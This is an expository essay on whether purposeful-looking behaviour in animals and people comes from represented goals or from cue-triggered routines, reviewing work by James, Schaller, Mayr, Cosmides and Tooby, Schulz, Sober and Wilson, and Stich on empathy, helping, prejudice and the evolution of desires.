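# Whether purposeful-looking behaviour comes from represented goals or from triggered routines

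## What it means for behaviour to have a represented goal

Psychologists, biologists and philosophers distinguish two ways behaviour can look purposeful. An individual may internally represent a result and act because the action would bring it about. Or a sight, sound or feeling may trigger a response that led to good results in the past, in the individual's own life or in the history of its species, without the individual representing any result. Researchers have studied the difference in lever-pressing rats, nesting insects, people who stop to help a stranger and, more recently, artificial agents.

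William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility." James said that the man eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more, and that he would probably laugh at anyone who asked him why. Mark Schaller quoted the passage in *Ancestral Environments and Motivated Social Perception* (2003) to support his own suggestion that people may often help others without representing any purpose in doing so.

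Nutrition is the function of eating because it is the effect that explains why evolution produced an appetite. Animals that did not eat left no descendants. Learning or a designer can also give a behaviour its function, and in all these cases the individual need not know what the function is. James's diner may know nothing about nutrition, but he may well have in mind the mutton on the sideboard and cross the room because that will get some of it onto his plate. He then has a represented goal, which is an internal state that stands for an outcome not yet present and helps to select actions because they would bring that outcome about.

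Some diners also have a purpose, meaning a further outcome that is their reason for adopting the immediate goal. (Schaller calls a represented purpose a "motive".) An athlete eats to be strong enough for tomorrow's race, and a guest takes a second helping to please the cook. James's man has no such purpose in mind.

Pleasure can lead the man to eat in two ways. The taste of one mouthful may simply prompt the next, or he may eat in order to get the pleasure he anticipates. His own enjoyment is his purpose only in the second case. James leaned towards the first, describing the link between the savoury sensation and the act it awakens as absolute, with no reason between them. The same ambiguity arises when someone feels a pang at another person's trouble and helps, since the pang may prompt the help even if the helper isn't trying to relieve the pang.

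### Representations, cues and routines

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, including something absent or not yet real. A shopper who remembers that there is no milk at home relies on a representation of a fridge she can't see, and her memory is wrong if somebody has bought milk since breakfast. Psychologists who study action define goals in similar terms. In *GOALIATH*, a paper on how goals could control behaviour, Hommel (2021) starts from Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states".

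To be a represented goal, a state must both stand for an outcome and help to select the action. Someone about to sneeze can foresee the sneeze, but the foresight does not help cause it. The same problem arises in brain imaging experiments that Hommel describes, in which people made movements that caused a picture of a face or a house to appear. Before they moved, the brain areas that code for faces or for houses were already active. This is good evidence that people anticipate the results of their movements, at least in tasks of this sort. It is weaker evidence for goals because, as Hommel points out, the anticipation might be a by-product that does not help cause the movement.

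A cue is a perceived or felt sign that can set off a response, as when a ringing phone makes people reach for their pockets. A cue-triggered routine is a response that a cue sets off without any representation of the outcome the response usually produces. A likely example is a car passenger who jabs the floor with their right foot when the vehicle in front brakes. The passenger has no pedal, so the jab cannot slow the car and is hard to explain as a means of stopping it.

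The simplest inborn routines are reflexes, which Schaller defines in the usual way as unlearned, unintended responses to sensory input. Sneezing is an everyday example, and James used it to illustrate how inevitably an instinctive act follows its stimulus.

Other routines, called habits, come from practice. In USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, the psychologist Asaf Mazar gives the example of people who drink coffee on waking or on the way to work, whether or not they are tired. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* describes how people who repeat a rewarding action in a stable setting form a memory that links the setting to the response. They may well have been pursuing a goal at the time; the coffee drinker, for example, presumably wanted to wake up. After enough mornings, though, the sight of the kitchen alone brings the response to mind, and the routine can continue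 after the person stops wanting its result.

This meaning of "habit" is narrower than the everyday one. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) observes that lay people call a behaviour a habit because it is frequent or persistent, whereas many researchers use the word to make a claim about what causes the behaviour. A woman who swims every morning to help her back, and who would stop if it didn't help, has a habit only in the everyday sense.

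### Why a behaviour evolved and what produces it now

Biologists routinely distinguish the function of a behaviour from its mechanism. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four answers, all of which he considered legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right environmental signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it. The days had shortened past a certain point. A mass of cold air had arrived that day with northerly winds. Mayr called the winter food shortage and the evolved constitution ultimate causes, and the short days and cold air, which acted on the bird's physiological state, proximate causes.

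Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, write that an ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists and a proximate explanation concerns how it works. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that biologists use "ultimate cause" for both a trait's history and its adaptive function, and he would drop the term. "Function" is the safer word for the benefit that explains why a trait spread.

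Represented goals and cue-triggered routines are both proximate causes, so an ultimate explanation is compatible with either. The warbler escapes starvation whether it represents a warm place full of insects and flies there, or short days and a cold wind merely set it flying in the right direction. Mayr wrote that a migrating bird acts "purposefully" because its genes contain a program for migrating. In that usage, the word refers to the function of the flight and implies nothing about what the bird represents.

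James had complained of this slide seventy years earlier. He thought writers on instinct named each instinct after the end it serves, such as self-preservation or maternity, and then wrote as if the animal were obeying the abstraction. A cat runs after mice, retreats from dogs and keeps out of water, and James saw no need to explain this by crediting the cat with any notion of life or death. He held that the sight of a running mouse makes the cat chase it. Philosophers make the same distinction when they discuss altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses mother bears that risk their lives to protect their cubs as an example of behaviour that benefits others, without implying that the bears act for the sake of their young.

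Learned behaviour has a much shorter history than instinct, but in both cases the reason a behaviour exists can differ from what triggers it now. A person's coffee routine exists because coffee helped on many past mornings, but being in the kitchen may be all that triggers it today.

### Three possible causes of a purposeful-looking act

Suppose that a man slips on an icy pavement and a passer-by helps him up. Schaller's chapter allows for three accounts of what went on in her:

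- She had a goal and adopted it for a purpose. She represented the man back on his feet, and she wanted him there for the sake of something further, perhaps so that he would be out of pain, perhaps so that her own distress at the sight would end.
- She had an immediate goal without a purpose. The sight of him, or the sympathy it aroused, gave her the goal of getting him up, and she chose her means accordingly, by finding firm footing or calling for a second pair of hands. She represented nothing beyond that.
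- She ran through a routine and had neither goal nor purpose. The sight of a falling body sent her arms out, and at no point did she represent the man upright.

Schaller proposed that helping out of sympathy has a goal but no purpose. He went further for certain prejudices, proposing a routine with neither a goal nor a purpose.

Schaller describes a goal as an intended plan of action, such as "help that person", but an intention to move one's arms in a certain way would also fit that description. Such an intention is a represented goal only if it also represents a result, such as the man being upright. If the usual movement fails, someone who represents the result can look for another way to reach it, while someone who has only the movement ready can repeat it or give up.

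A goal can be without a purpose, because every chain of purposes stops somewhere. If the passer-by wants the man upright so that he will be out of pain, and wants him out of pain for no further reason, then ending his pain is a goal without a purpose. The question is where her chain stops, and whether she represents anything beyond the immediate result of her action.

Real behaviour often mixes these causes. A driver may set out for the airport because she represents catching a plane, and change gear out of habit all the way there. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) warn against treating behaviour as either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals, and would prefer researchers to ask when each kind of control takes over and how the two interact. That seems right, and it means that the three accounts fit best when applied to a particular piece of behaviour at a particular moment,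 rather than to a whole person or species.

Schaller writes that people may represent goals and purposes without being conscious of them, and Austin and Vancouver also allow for this. A man who needs a parking space may slow down at every gap in the row of cars while deep in conversation, and later have no memory of doing so. The goal would still have guided his driving. De Houwer adds that automatic behaviour need not be stimulus-driven, so the speed and ease of an action are poor evidence that no goal lies behind it. Awareness of an action is equally poor evidence that a goal does lie behind it, since people are fully conscious when they sneeze.

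### Why watching is not enough

People readily see goals in movement. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of moving geometric shapes and described it as a story about characters with motives. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later showed that a very simple machine could give a similar impression. One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors in front and a motor on each rear wheel, with the left sensor wired to the right motor and the right sensor to the left. When a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. An onlooker would call this pursuit, though nothing in the wiring represents reaching the lamp. Discussing both cases, Hommel concludes that the goal an observer describes exists in the first place in the observer's head. Experiments are needed to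 determine whether anything in the creature corresponds to it.

People are little better at explaining their own behaviour. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) suggested that people may credit others with plans too often and with habits too seldom, but left this for future research to test. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) found a similar pattern in an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants explained their behaviour mainly by their inner states, even when they were paid for accuracy. These results show that a sincere explanation can be wrong about the cause of behaviour. Because a mood is not a goal, they do not show that the participants lacked represented goals.

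Even an unbiased observer often couldn't tell whether an act came from a well-adapted routine or a goal, because both lead to the same behaviour. For example, a crying baby usually needs something, and picking the baby up often helps. A parent with a bare routine picks the baby up in response to the cry. A parent who represents the baby's comfort, and knows how to bring it about, does the same because the cry is evidence that comfort is lacking. Natural selection and learning tend to preserve routines whose cues accompany good outcomes. A routine therefore closely matches goal-directed behaviour in the setting where it took shape, and it does so more closely the better it works.

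*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes Tom, who has a beer after work. If he drinks it because he wants to get drunk, he would accept another drink with the same effect. If he drinks it out of habit, his drinking depends more on the time and place than on the beer's effect. On an ordinary evening, with beer in the fridge, both accounts predict that he opens a bottle. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the laboratory version. A rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet and values it, or, after long practice under some conditions, because its surroundings trigger the pressing. The pressing looks the same in both cases, so experimenters distinguish them by changing the outcome.

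James thought the cause of a behaviour could change during one animal's life while the behaviour stayed the same. A hen sitting on her first eggs has no idea of the chicks to come. By her second nest she has hatched a brood, and James argued that some expectation of chicks must now accompany the sitting and strengthen the impulse. He inferred this from what a hen could remember and had no experiment to support it. A hen that remembers chicks might still sit purely because eggs are there, and watching her sit wouldn't reveal the cause.

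The accounts predict different behaviour only when the cue and the outcome are separated. For example, a parent who knows that the crying comes from a recording hears the cue but has no baby to comfort. Separately, a feverish baby that lies silent needs comfort but does not cry.

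## The evolutionary argument that helping needs no represented purpose

Social psychologists agree that people who feel empathic concern for someone, such as sympathy or compassion, are more likely to help that person. When Schaller wrote his chapter, they had been arguing for years about why. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, including Schaller, had proposed that empathy is unpleasant and that people help in order to feel better. Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis proposed that empathy gives people the purpose of making the other person better off. Both sides assumed that the helper represents some purpose, but Schaller suggested that helpers may often represent none.

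### From kinship and reciprocity to helping a stranger

Schaller starts from the small tribal groups in which human ancestors lived for a long time. Membership was fairly stable, so people dealt with the same companions repeatedly, and many of them were relatives. Someone who helped a companion was more likely to receive help later, and someone who helped a relative also helped to spread the genes they shared. Through either effect, genes that inclined people to help could become more common.

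Helping also has drawbacks. Schaller compares it with running, which is useful but tiring, so people run only when it is worth the effort. Similarly, selection would have favoured people who helped mainly when the person in need was a relative or was likely to return the favour.

Nobody can see directly whether a companion shares their genes or will repay a kindness. Schaller finds it implausible that human ancestors consciously chose the right people to help, and proposes that they responded to cues. A familiar face or membership of the same group was a sign that someone would reciprocate, and physical similarity was a sign of kinship.

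Such cues are easy to overlook, but an emotion absorbs people and pushes them to act at once. Fear makes people run from danger, and Schaller proposes that empathy evolved to make them help. He cites studies in which people felt more empathy for those who were familiar or similar to them. In his account, a cue automatically triggers empathy, and empathy automatically triggers an intention to help. The helper need not represent kinship, future favours, the other person's welfare or her own relief.

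Because empathy responds to cues, people can feel it for someone who is neither kin nor likely to repay them. Schaller mentions the con artist in the film *Six Degrees of Separation*, who exploits a wealthy couple's generosity by posing as a close friend of their son. Psychologists do something similar when they ask participants to imagine a stranger's situation from the stranger's point of view. The participants then help the stranger as much as people ordinarily help only friends and family.

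Other psychologists had already argued that helping could become automatic through practice. John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand, for example, held that a goal someone repeatedly adopts in a situation can later become active there without deliberation. Schaller's proposal attributes the automatic response to the history of the species rather than to practice, so a person could have it without having rehearsed it.

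This is the weaker of his two claims, since empathy still activates the goal "help that person". Hostility to outsiders is the only case where he suggests that the goal may be missing too.

### Executing adaptations

Schaller's reasoning is close to a thesis of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, often summarised as the claim that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce, and fitness is, roughly, success in passing on genes. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the human mind as a large collection of evolved programs, each triggered by particular cues. The programs exist because they produced behaviour that worked for ancestral hunter-gatherers. People now live very differently, so there is "no guarantee" that the same behaviour still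 promotes reproduction.

One of their examples concerns visual attention. Participants looked at two almost identical photographs of a scene, which alternated rapidly, and tried to spot the difference. Nobody had asked them to look out for animals, but they noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, even though watching traffic matters far more to a modern student's survival than watching animals does. They even did better with a small bird at the edge of a scene than with a large building in the middle. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have an evolved system for monitoring animals, which runs whether or not it is useful now.

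Evolution would not have relied on a represented goal of fitness, because reproductive success depends on what happens to descendants over generations, which nobody can observe at the moment of acting, and human ancestors had no concept of a gene. They could respond to sweetness, a baby's cry or a familiar face, all of which tended to accompany reproductive success. People still respond to such things when they no longer lead to reproduction. Couples who use contraception, for example, still want sex. Somebody today could set out to have as many descendants as possible, but that ambition is too rare to explain why people in general care for their relatives.

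People can have represented goals even if fitness is not one of them. Suppose a woman sees a friend in pain, wants the pain to stop, and considers whether to fetch tablets, call a doctor or sit with him. If selection explains why a friend's pain affects people this way, she is executing an adaptation. She also has a represented goal, to stop her friend's pain, which does not refer to fitness. Cosmides and Tooby themselves hold that evolved programs contain representations and concepts, and accept that people direct some of their attention according to goals they have chosen.

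Their thesis therefore supports one half of Schaller's argument. He gives the example of a man who seeks a high-status job. Men may strive for status because it helped men attract mates, but that is no reason to think the man has mates in mind when he applies. Similarly, repayment and kinship may explain why people feel empathy without being part of what an empathic person wants. Whether she wants the other person to be better off is a separate question.

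### Whether purposeless helping occurs or only could occur

Schaller contrasts conscious deliberation about whom to help with cues that trigger the intention to help, and he finds the cues more plausible. But cues could also trigger a purpose. A familiar face might arouse empathy, empathy might make the helper want the other person to be all right, and she might then help for that purpose. She would help just as selectively as in Schaller's version, without having to think about kinship or repayment. The evolutionary account explains why certain people arouse empathy, but not how empathy leads to helping.

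The fact that people help strangers doesn't settle the matter either. A couple would take in a young man who falsely claimed to be their son's friend whether they had a reflexive intention to help or sincerely wanted their son's friend to be safe. Their mistake shows that helping can miss the benefits for which it evolved, but it doesn't show whether they had a purpose.

Schaller also suggests that routines linking cues to helping would have been an efficient way to make helping selective, presumably because the brain does less work if it doesn't have to represent a purpose. But for helping, leaving out the purpose may save the brain very little work. People in need may be choking, lost, hungry or bereaved, and no single movement helps them all. Schaller can account for this variety because he allows empathy to activate a goal, which the helper can then pursue by different means. To choose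 the means, though, she has to represent what is wrong and what would put it right. If she understands that a man is choking and will breathe again if the food comes out, she already represents him as better off. Batson's hypothesis adds only that she acts for the sake of that result.

Representing a purpose may also be worth the extra resources it takes, since a helper who cares whether the man breathes will try something else if her first attempt fails. Selection depends on how well a mechanism works as well as how few resources it uses, so efficiency alone cannot show that people help without a purpose.

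It is also not always clear how a helper with only the goal "help that person" would differ from the altruist Batson describes. Suppose she slaps a choking man on the back. If she wants him to breathe again, and wants this for no further reason, the dispute is largely about words. The dispute is substantive only if she would be satisfied once she had slapped him, even if he was still choking. Schaller does not make clear which of these goals he has in mind.

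Schaller's other main argument is that nobody has direct evidence of an altruistic purpose. He writes that the best evidence for Batson's hypothesis would be data showing that the mental structures associated with such a purpose were active, and that no such data existed. He adds that this is no surprise, because it is difficult to measure whether a represented purpose is present. But failing to find such a purpose counts against it only if a search would probably have found it. Schaller also has no direct measurement of a purposeless intention to help.

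The indirect evidence does not favour either side. In some of Batson's experiments, empathic people kept helping even when they could have improved their mood without helping. This counts against the idea that they helped in order to feel better. Batson took it as support for an altruistic purpose, but Schaller rightly points out that people would behave the same way if empathy triggered helping without any purpose.

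So the argument shows that purposeless helping could have evolved and that Batson's results do not exclude it, but not that such helping occurs. Schaller is fairly cautious, writing that the effect of empathy "may often be reflexive and purposeless" and accepting that some empathic helping has a purpose. But an account of what would have been useful to ancestral humans cannot establish that empathy often works this way. He acknowledges that researchers can rarely verify such evolutionary stories, and he values them mainly as a source of hypotheses to test.

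### Predictions about cost and deliberation

Schaller thinks that experiments could distinguish his account from Batson's. He draws on earlier research suggesting that automatic responses tend to break down when they require more than a small sacrifice. If empathy triggers helping automatically, then empathic people should be no more helpful than others when helping requires a great sacrifice. In his view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis gives no reason to expect this, since the other person still needs help. He cites an experiment by Batson and colleagues in which empathy no longer increased helping when the helper would have suffered a great deal. He concedes that people who help to improve their own mood might behave the same way.

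Schaller predicts more generally that anything that makes empathic people respond thoughtfully should reduce their tendency to help strangers. For example, empathy should increase helping most among people who like to make social decisions by intuition, and less among people who enjoy careful reasoning. He thinks this result would fit his account better than any of the usual motive-based explanations.

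Sadness complicates Schaller's account because it often accompanies empathy and tends to make people more deliberative. An empathic person who is also sad may therefore think about what she is doing and help for a purpose, such as cheering herself up. Schaller intends his account mainly for cases where sadness does not have this effect.

### Hostility to outsiders

Schaller bases his stronger claim on what he calls intergroup vigilance theory. He assumes that unexpected meetings with other groups were often dangerous for ancestral humans. Anyone who believed that outsiders were hostile and untrustworthy would have tended to avoid them and so escape injury. But constant vigilance takes effort, so being vigilant would have been most useful where people were likely to meet outsiders and be harmed by them. Selection could therefore have linked prejudiced beliefs to cues of such situations, such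 as being outnumbered or in the dark.

On this theory, darkness could make people think worse of outsiders even though they don't intend to and have no goal of avoiding outsiders. Schaller argues that a goal of avoidance would make little sense in many modern situations. For example, a student who rates a distant nation on a questionnaire is not about to meet anyone from it.

Schaller, Park and Faulkner (2003), in *Prehistoric dangers and contemporary prejudices*, report two experiments on darkness. In 1998 they asked 17 high-school students in Vancouver to rate, on scales from 1 to 10, how hostile, trustworthy, ignorant and open-minded people from Iraq and Canada are. Ignorance is about as unflattering as hostility, and open-mindedness about as flattering as trustworthiness, but they have less to do with danger. One group answered in a lit, windowless room. For the other, the experimenter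 turned off the lights just before reading out the questions.

On the danger-related traits, the students rated Canadians more favourably than Iraqis by 1.60 points in the light and 2.71 points in the dark. On the other traits the gap was 1.30 points in the light and 1.18 in the dark. With so few students, this is weak evidence. A two-sided test gave a probability of .086 that chance alone would produce so large a difference between the two patterns, above the usual threshold of .05. Each condition also had only one session, so something other than the lighting may have differed between them.

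In a more careful experiment in 1999, the experimenters randomly assigned 69 university students to light or darkness. The students first filled in a questionnaire on how dangerous they believed the world to be. Among those who scored high, the gap in favour of Canadians on the danger-related traits was 1.71 points in the light and 3.24 in the dark, while among those who scored low it was 1.91 in the light and 1.09 in the dark. The effect of darkness thus depended on the students' existing beliefs about danger, a statistically reliable interaction (p = .008). The other traits showed no meaningful effects. Schaller and colleagues leave open whether darkness really reduces prejudice in people who feel safe.

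Schaller, Park and Mueller (2003), in *Fear of the dark*, examined stereotypes of Black people among non-Black students in Canada. In one study, students saw photographs of nine young African-American men in either dim light or near-total darkness, then rated how strongly various traits were part of the popular stereotype of Black people. Schaller and colleagues report that students who were in the dark and believed the world to be dangerous gave traits such as "criminal" higher ratings than other students did. The effects on traits such as "lazy" were weaker. The other study used the implicit association test, a computer task that uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate two categories. Darkness and a belief in danger had a similar joint effect on the association between "African" and "danger".

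*Evolved danger avoidance and implicit racial stereotypes* (Park, 2002) describes the same pattern on the same test. This thesis probably reports the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Other researchers have since used darkness in experiments, but without repeating these designs. In *Faces in the dark*, Nakashima, Morimoto and colleagues (2014) tested how well 43 students in Kyoto remembered faces. Darkness made anxious students, but not calmer ones, worse at remembering angry faces. This supports the idea that darkness matters most to people who already feel threatened, but the experiment did not involve outsiders.

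Wu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A Price Paid for Our Internal Strife*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They used a sham personality test to sort 120 Chinese students into "red" and "green" types, then asked them to rate the beauty of faces labelled as one type or the other. The students preferred faces of the other type, by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale in the light and 0.15 in the dark. Wu and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that the students perceived more danger from their own group than from outsiders. The groups were artificial and the ratings concerned beauty, so the result doesn't refute the Canadian findings, but it shows that an evolutionary account can accommodate opposite effects of darkness, depending on which group one assumes to be more threatening.

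The Canadian experiments are better evidence about the cue than about the absence of a goal. Schaller and colleagues reasonably argue that if darkness had merely aroused the students or made them feel anonymous, they would have judged every trait more harshly. But the students may still have had a goal. A person nervous in the dark may want to stay safe, and that goal could bring thoughts of danger to mind more readily.

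Schaller considers whether darkness activates an unconscious goal of perceiving outsiders as dangerous. He replies that people are unlikely to have acquired such a goal through experience, because they show the prejudice even towards groups they have hardly ever met. But people can learn about a group without meeting it. Iraq had been in the news since the Gulf War of 1991, and students in one of the studies were asked about a stereotype they had picked up from their culture. In *Intergroup Prejudices and Intergroup Conflicts*, Schaller and Neuberg give learning a larger role, suggesting that evolution has prepared people to learn to associate outsiders with danger. They cite evidence that people with close relationships across group boundaries learn this less readily.

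Schaller puts the burden of proof on those who believe in a goal. He says it is logically impossible to prove that no goal was present, so he asks for evidence of one, or for a reason to prefer that explanation to a more efficient process without a goal. The appeal to efficiency is more convincing for perceptions of hostility than for helping. Someone who comes to see a group as hostile does not have to choose among means of doing so, and representing the result would add little.

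For the same reason, the argument that prejudice can arise without a goal does not extend easily to the behaviour that follows from it. A woman walking home may see a stranger as a threat simply because the street is dark, not because of any goal she has. But if she crosses the road to keep away from him, and crosses back when he does the same, avoiding him has become her goal.

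## When natural selection should favour represented goals

Schaller suggested that evolution favoured purposeless helping partly because responding to a cue takes less effort than representing a purpose. Several philosophers, however, have used similar reasoning to argue that in some environments an animal does better, and may even save effort, by representing what it wants.

### Unreliable cues

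An animal that relies on a single cue does well only while the cue accompanies what matters. A rabbit that bolts whenever a shadow passes over it will escape some hawks, but it will also run from clouds. Other animals can also exploit a cue, as when a cuckoo chick begs in a warbler's nest and the warbler feeds it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that single cues fail in these ways when the environment is noisy or other animals deceive.

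An animal can use several cues to protect itself, such as the sight, smell and sound of a predator. Armin Schulz points out in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that an animal without representations has to link each perception separately to the same response, which is redundant. It could instead combine the perceptions into one internal state that stands for a nearby predator, and link only that state to taking cover. A review of Schulz's 2018 book *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions an example in which such grouping cuts the number of stored responses from 16 to eight.

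An internal state that represents a nearby predator is more like a belief than a goal, because it represents something already there rather than an outcome the animal could bring about. The animal may still take cover through a triggered routine. Unreliable cues are therefore a reason to represent the situation, but not by themselves a reason to represent goals.

An internal state can also be useful without representing anything. A reader of Schulz's essay gave the example of circadian rhythms, which keep track of the time of day even when something blocks the light. Schulz replied that an organism that merely reacts to its internal clock is still acting by reflex, because he counts detecting an internal state as a kind of perception. By the same reasoning, a pang of sympathy that triggers a fixed response is also just a cue for a reflex.

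### Long lists of responses

Schulz argues that goals let an animal work out what to do instead of storing a separate response for every occasion. Suppose an animal lives among ten landmarks, including a stream, a berry patch and its burrow, and at various times needs water, food or rest. If it runs on routines, it must store a response for each need at each landmark, such as turning left at the dead oak when thirsty, which makes 3 × 10 = 30 responses. If it has goals, it must store only 13 items: three goals (to be at the stream, at the berries or in the burrow) and ten facts about where the landmarks lie, from which it can work out where walking in any direction will take it.

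A fourth need would add ten links to the first animal's list but only one goal to the second's. If their burrows flooded and they dug new ones elsewhere, the first animal might have to relearn what to do at all ten landmarks when tired, while the second would only have to learn where its new burrow was. But an animal with a single need would gain nothing from having a goal, since it would store 11 items instead of ten.

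Schulz's chapter *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making* ("conative" means desire-like) traces the benefits of represented goals to patterns in how an animal responds to the world. The benefit of grouping cues comes instead from patterns in the world itself.

An animal with goals has to compute a route every time it moves. Schulz accepts that this is slower and takes more attention than following a triggered routine, which could be fatal when a hawk is overhead. He therefore expects goals to evolve where the right response depends on more than a few perceptions, where an animal can compute it fairly easily, and where the environment often changes. He gives the example of a great ape deciding which coalition to join. The group's membership changes, so fixed responses would soon stop working, but the ape can usually take its time and consider just a few things, such as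 the size of the coalition and its own rank.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schulz never explains how to measure cognitive efficiency. A reflex-driven animal doesn't look through a list of 30 responses before choosing one. Its nervous system uses energy, but it is unclear how to compare that with the resources needed to store and manipulate representations. So although the figures of 30 and 13 show how much each animal has to store, they don't show which animal is more efficient.

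The count also assumes that every situation needs its own response, which isn't always true. The reviewer describes how a female cricket finds a chirping male. Her ears are placed so that the sound reaching them steers her towards him from many starting points. She doesn't need an internal representation of where he is, a long list of responses or a goal. Goals save storage only where no simple rule like this works.

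### What a caring parent wants

No simple rule covers all that a human child needs over many years. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson assumed that human parents look after their children because of desires, and asked what parents want for its own sake. Philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake an ultimate desire, which is unrelated to Mayr's ultimate causes. A parent is a psychological altruist if she has an ultimate desire for her child's welfare. She is a hedonist if her only ultimate desires are to feel pleasure and avoid pain, and she helps her child because its troubles make her feel bad. She could also have both kinds of desire.

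Sober and Wilson compared these possibilities by three criteria. The first was availability, since selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it. The others were how reliably the trait made parents provide care and how much energy it took to build and maintain. They saw no reason to think that altruism was less available than hedonism or used more energy, so they based their case on reliability.

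Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examined four of their arguments. Two concern a hedonistic parent, who helps her child only if the thought of the child in trouble makes her feel bad. Sometimes it may not, and the feeling must also be strong enough to outweigh other pleasures, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear has the same weaknesses. Natural selection could in principle have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead it gave them fear, and made a tiger on the path much more frightening than the risk of stubbing a toe while running away. It might have used feelings to secure parental care as well.

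Sober and Wilson next argue that a parent with both kinds of desire has a backup. If each desire led her to help on nine occasions out of ten, independently of the other, at least one would do so on 99 out of 100. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks and often don't evolve. Humans have only one heart, for example. Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its drawbacks.

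Stich finds the last argument much stronger. A hedonist wants to help only because she believes something like "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", and she could lose that belief. She might help and feel no better, or a friend might persuade her that she would be happier if she left the child to cry. Her desire to help would then disappear, whereas an altruist's desire doesn't depend on any such belief.

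But the hedonist's assumption might be what Stich calls a "sub-doxastic" state, which resembles a belief and plays a part in reasoning but hardly changes when a person's other beliefs do. The grammatical rules that Noam Chomsky thinks underlie speech are an example. Someone who adopts a mistaken theory of those rules goes on speaking as before. If evolution fixed the assumption "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" in the same way, neither experience nor argument would easily dislodge it. The parent would then help as reliably as an altruist, though still for the sake of her own feelings.

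Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out that parents are like this. He is right, but his reply doesn't help Schaller's case. An altruistic parent and a hedonistic one both want to do what will most help the child, and both use what they know to choose the means. The dispute is about the purpose behind that goal. Both sides take the goal for granted, and neither compares such parents with one whose behaviour comes from triggered routines.

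### Cues that trigger desires

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, include routines in their comparison. They regard mechanisms without desires as the default explanation of helping, because these evolved first and evolve more easily. In their view, automatic helping is neither altruistic nor egoistic because it involves no desire. For example, a cow whose milk-ejection reflex provides people with milk is being neither generous nor selfish.

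Once a species acts on desires, selection can add a direct desire to help. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that brains may have evolved to respond to a crying baby with an urge to soothe it, possibly by arousing empathy. The cry is a cue, as it would be in a routine, but here it triggers a goal. A parent with that goal can try milk, then rocking, then a clean nappy, and stop when the baby is calm. Her behaviour is both triggered by a cue and directed at a goal, so evidence that a familiar face or a pang of empathy immediately triggers helping would not rule out a represented goal.

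She may also count as an altruist. Piccinini and Schulz apply the word to anyone who acts on an immediate urge to help another, even without deliberating or representing exactly what the help should achieve. Schaller would describe much of the same behaviour as purposeless.

Piccinini and Schulz also give a reason why selection might favour a direct desire to help over a selfish calculation. Whether helping benefits the helper's genes depends on kinship, the chance of repayment, and other factors such as whether the group punishes those who don't help. An egoist who tried to work out her own advantage every time would often lack this information. Someone who simply wants to help certain individuals doesn't need it.

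This is a good argument against an egoist who calculates, but it is weaker against the hedonist Stich describes. That hedonist has a fixed assumption that neglecting her child will make her feel bad, so she can skip most of the calculation too. She needs only a little more reasoning than an altruist, and nobody has shown that the difference is large enough for selection to act on.

Piccinini and Schulz distinguish two ways an ultimate desire to help can arise. In classical altruism, the main source is an inborn disposition that evolved at least partly because it helped others to reproduce. In nonclassical altruism, the desire comes from a mechanism, chiefly the ability to learn from reward, that evolved only because it benefited its owner. They suggest that soldiers come to care about their comrades this second way, through training, combat, rewards and punishments. A soldier who has learned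 to care wants his comrades to be safe for their own sake, not for the rewards. However, reward can strengthen a desire to help only after the desire has first occurred.

### Where each mechanism should occur

These models predict different mechanisms in different circumstances:

| Mechanism | Conditions that favour it | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-triggered routine | A few reliable cues call for the same response | Cooperation in most social insects |
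| Inborn desire to help | Helping reliably pays and the need is easy to recognise, but the best action varies | Parents caring for needy offspring |
| Learned desire to help | Whether helping pays varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime | Wolves or vampire bats, whose companions may take without giving |
| Calculation of one's own advantage | The helper can foresee the return | Doing a favour for someone who will have to repay it |

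A biologist could use the table to decide where to look for goals, but not to establish that a particular species has them. A species may rely on routines even where selection would favour goals, because no ancestor had the beginnings of a suitable mechanism (Sober and Wilson's first criterion, availability). Its environment may also have changed since its mechanism evolved. And whether goals would have increased fitness overall depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the energy an ancestral brain would have needed to compute its choices.

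Observing behaviour in the wild may not help much either. Schulz thinks representations mainly help animals do more efficiently what they could also do by reflex. He concedes that some decisions would be hard to make by reflex, such as choosing to act on a cause rather than on one of its side effects. Even there, he thinks an animal without representations could come close if it learned quickly enough which action works. If he is right, two species could behave almost identically even if only one had goals.

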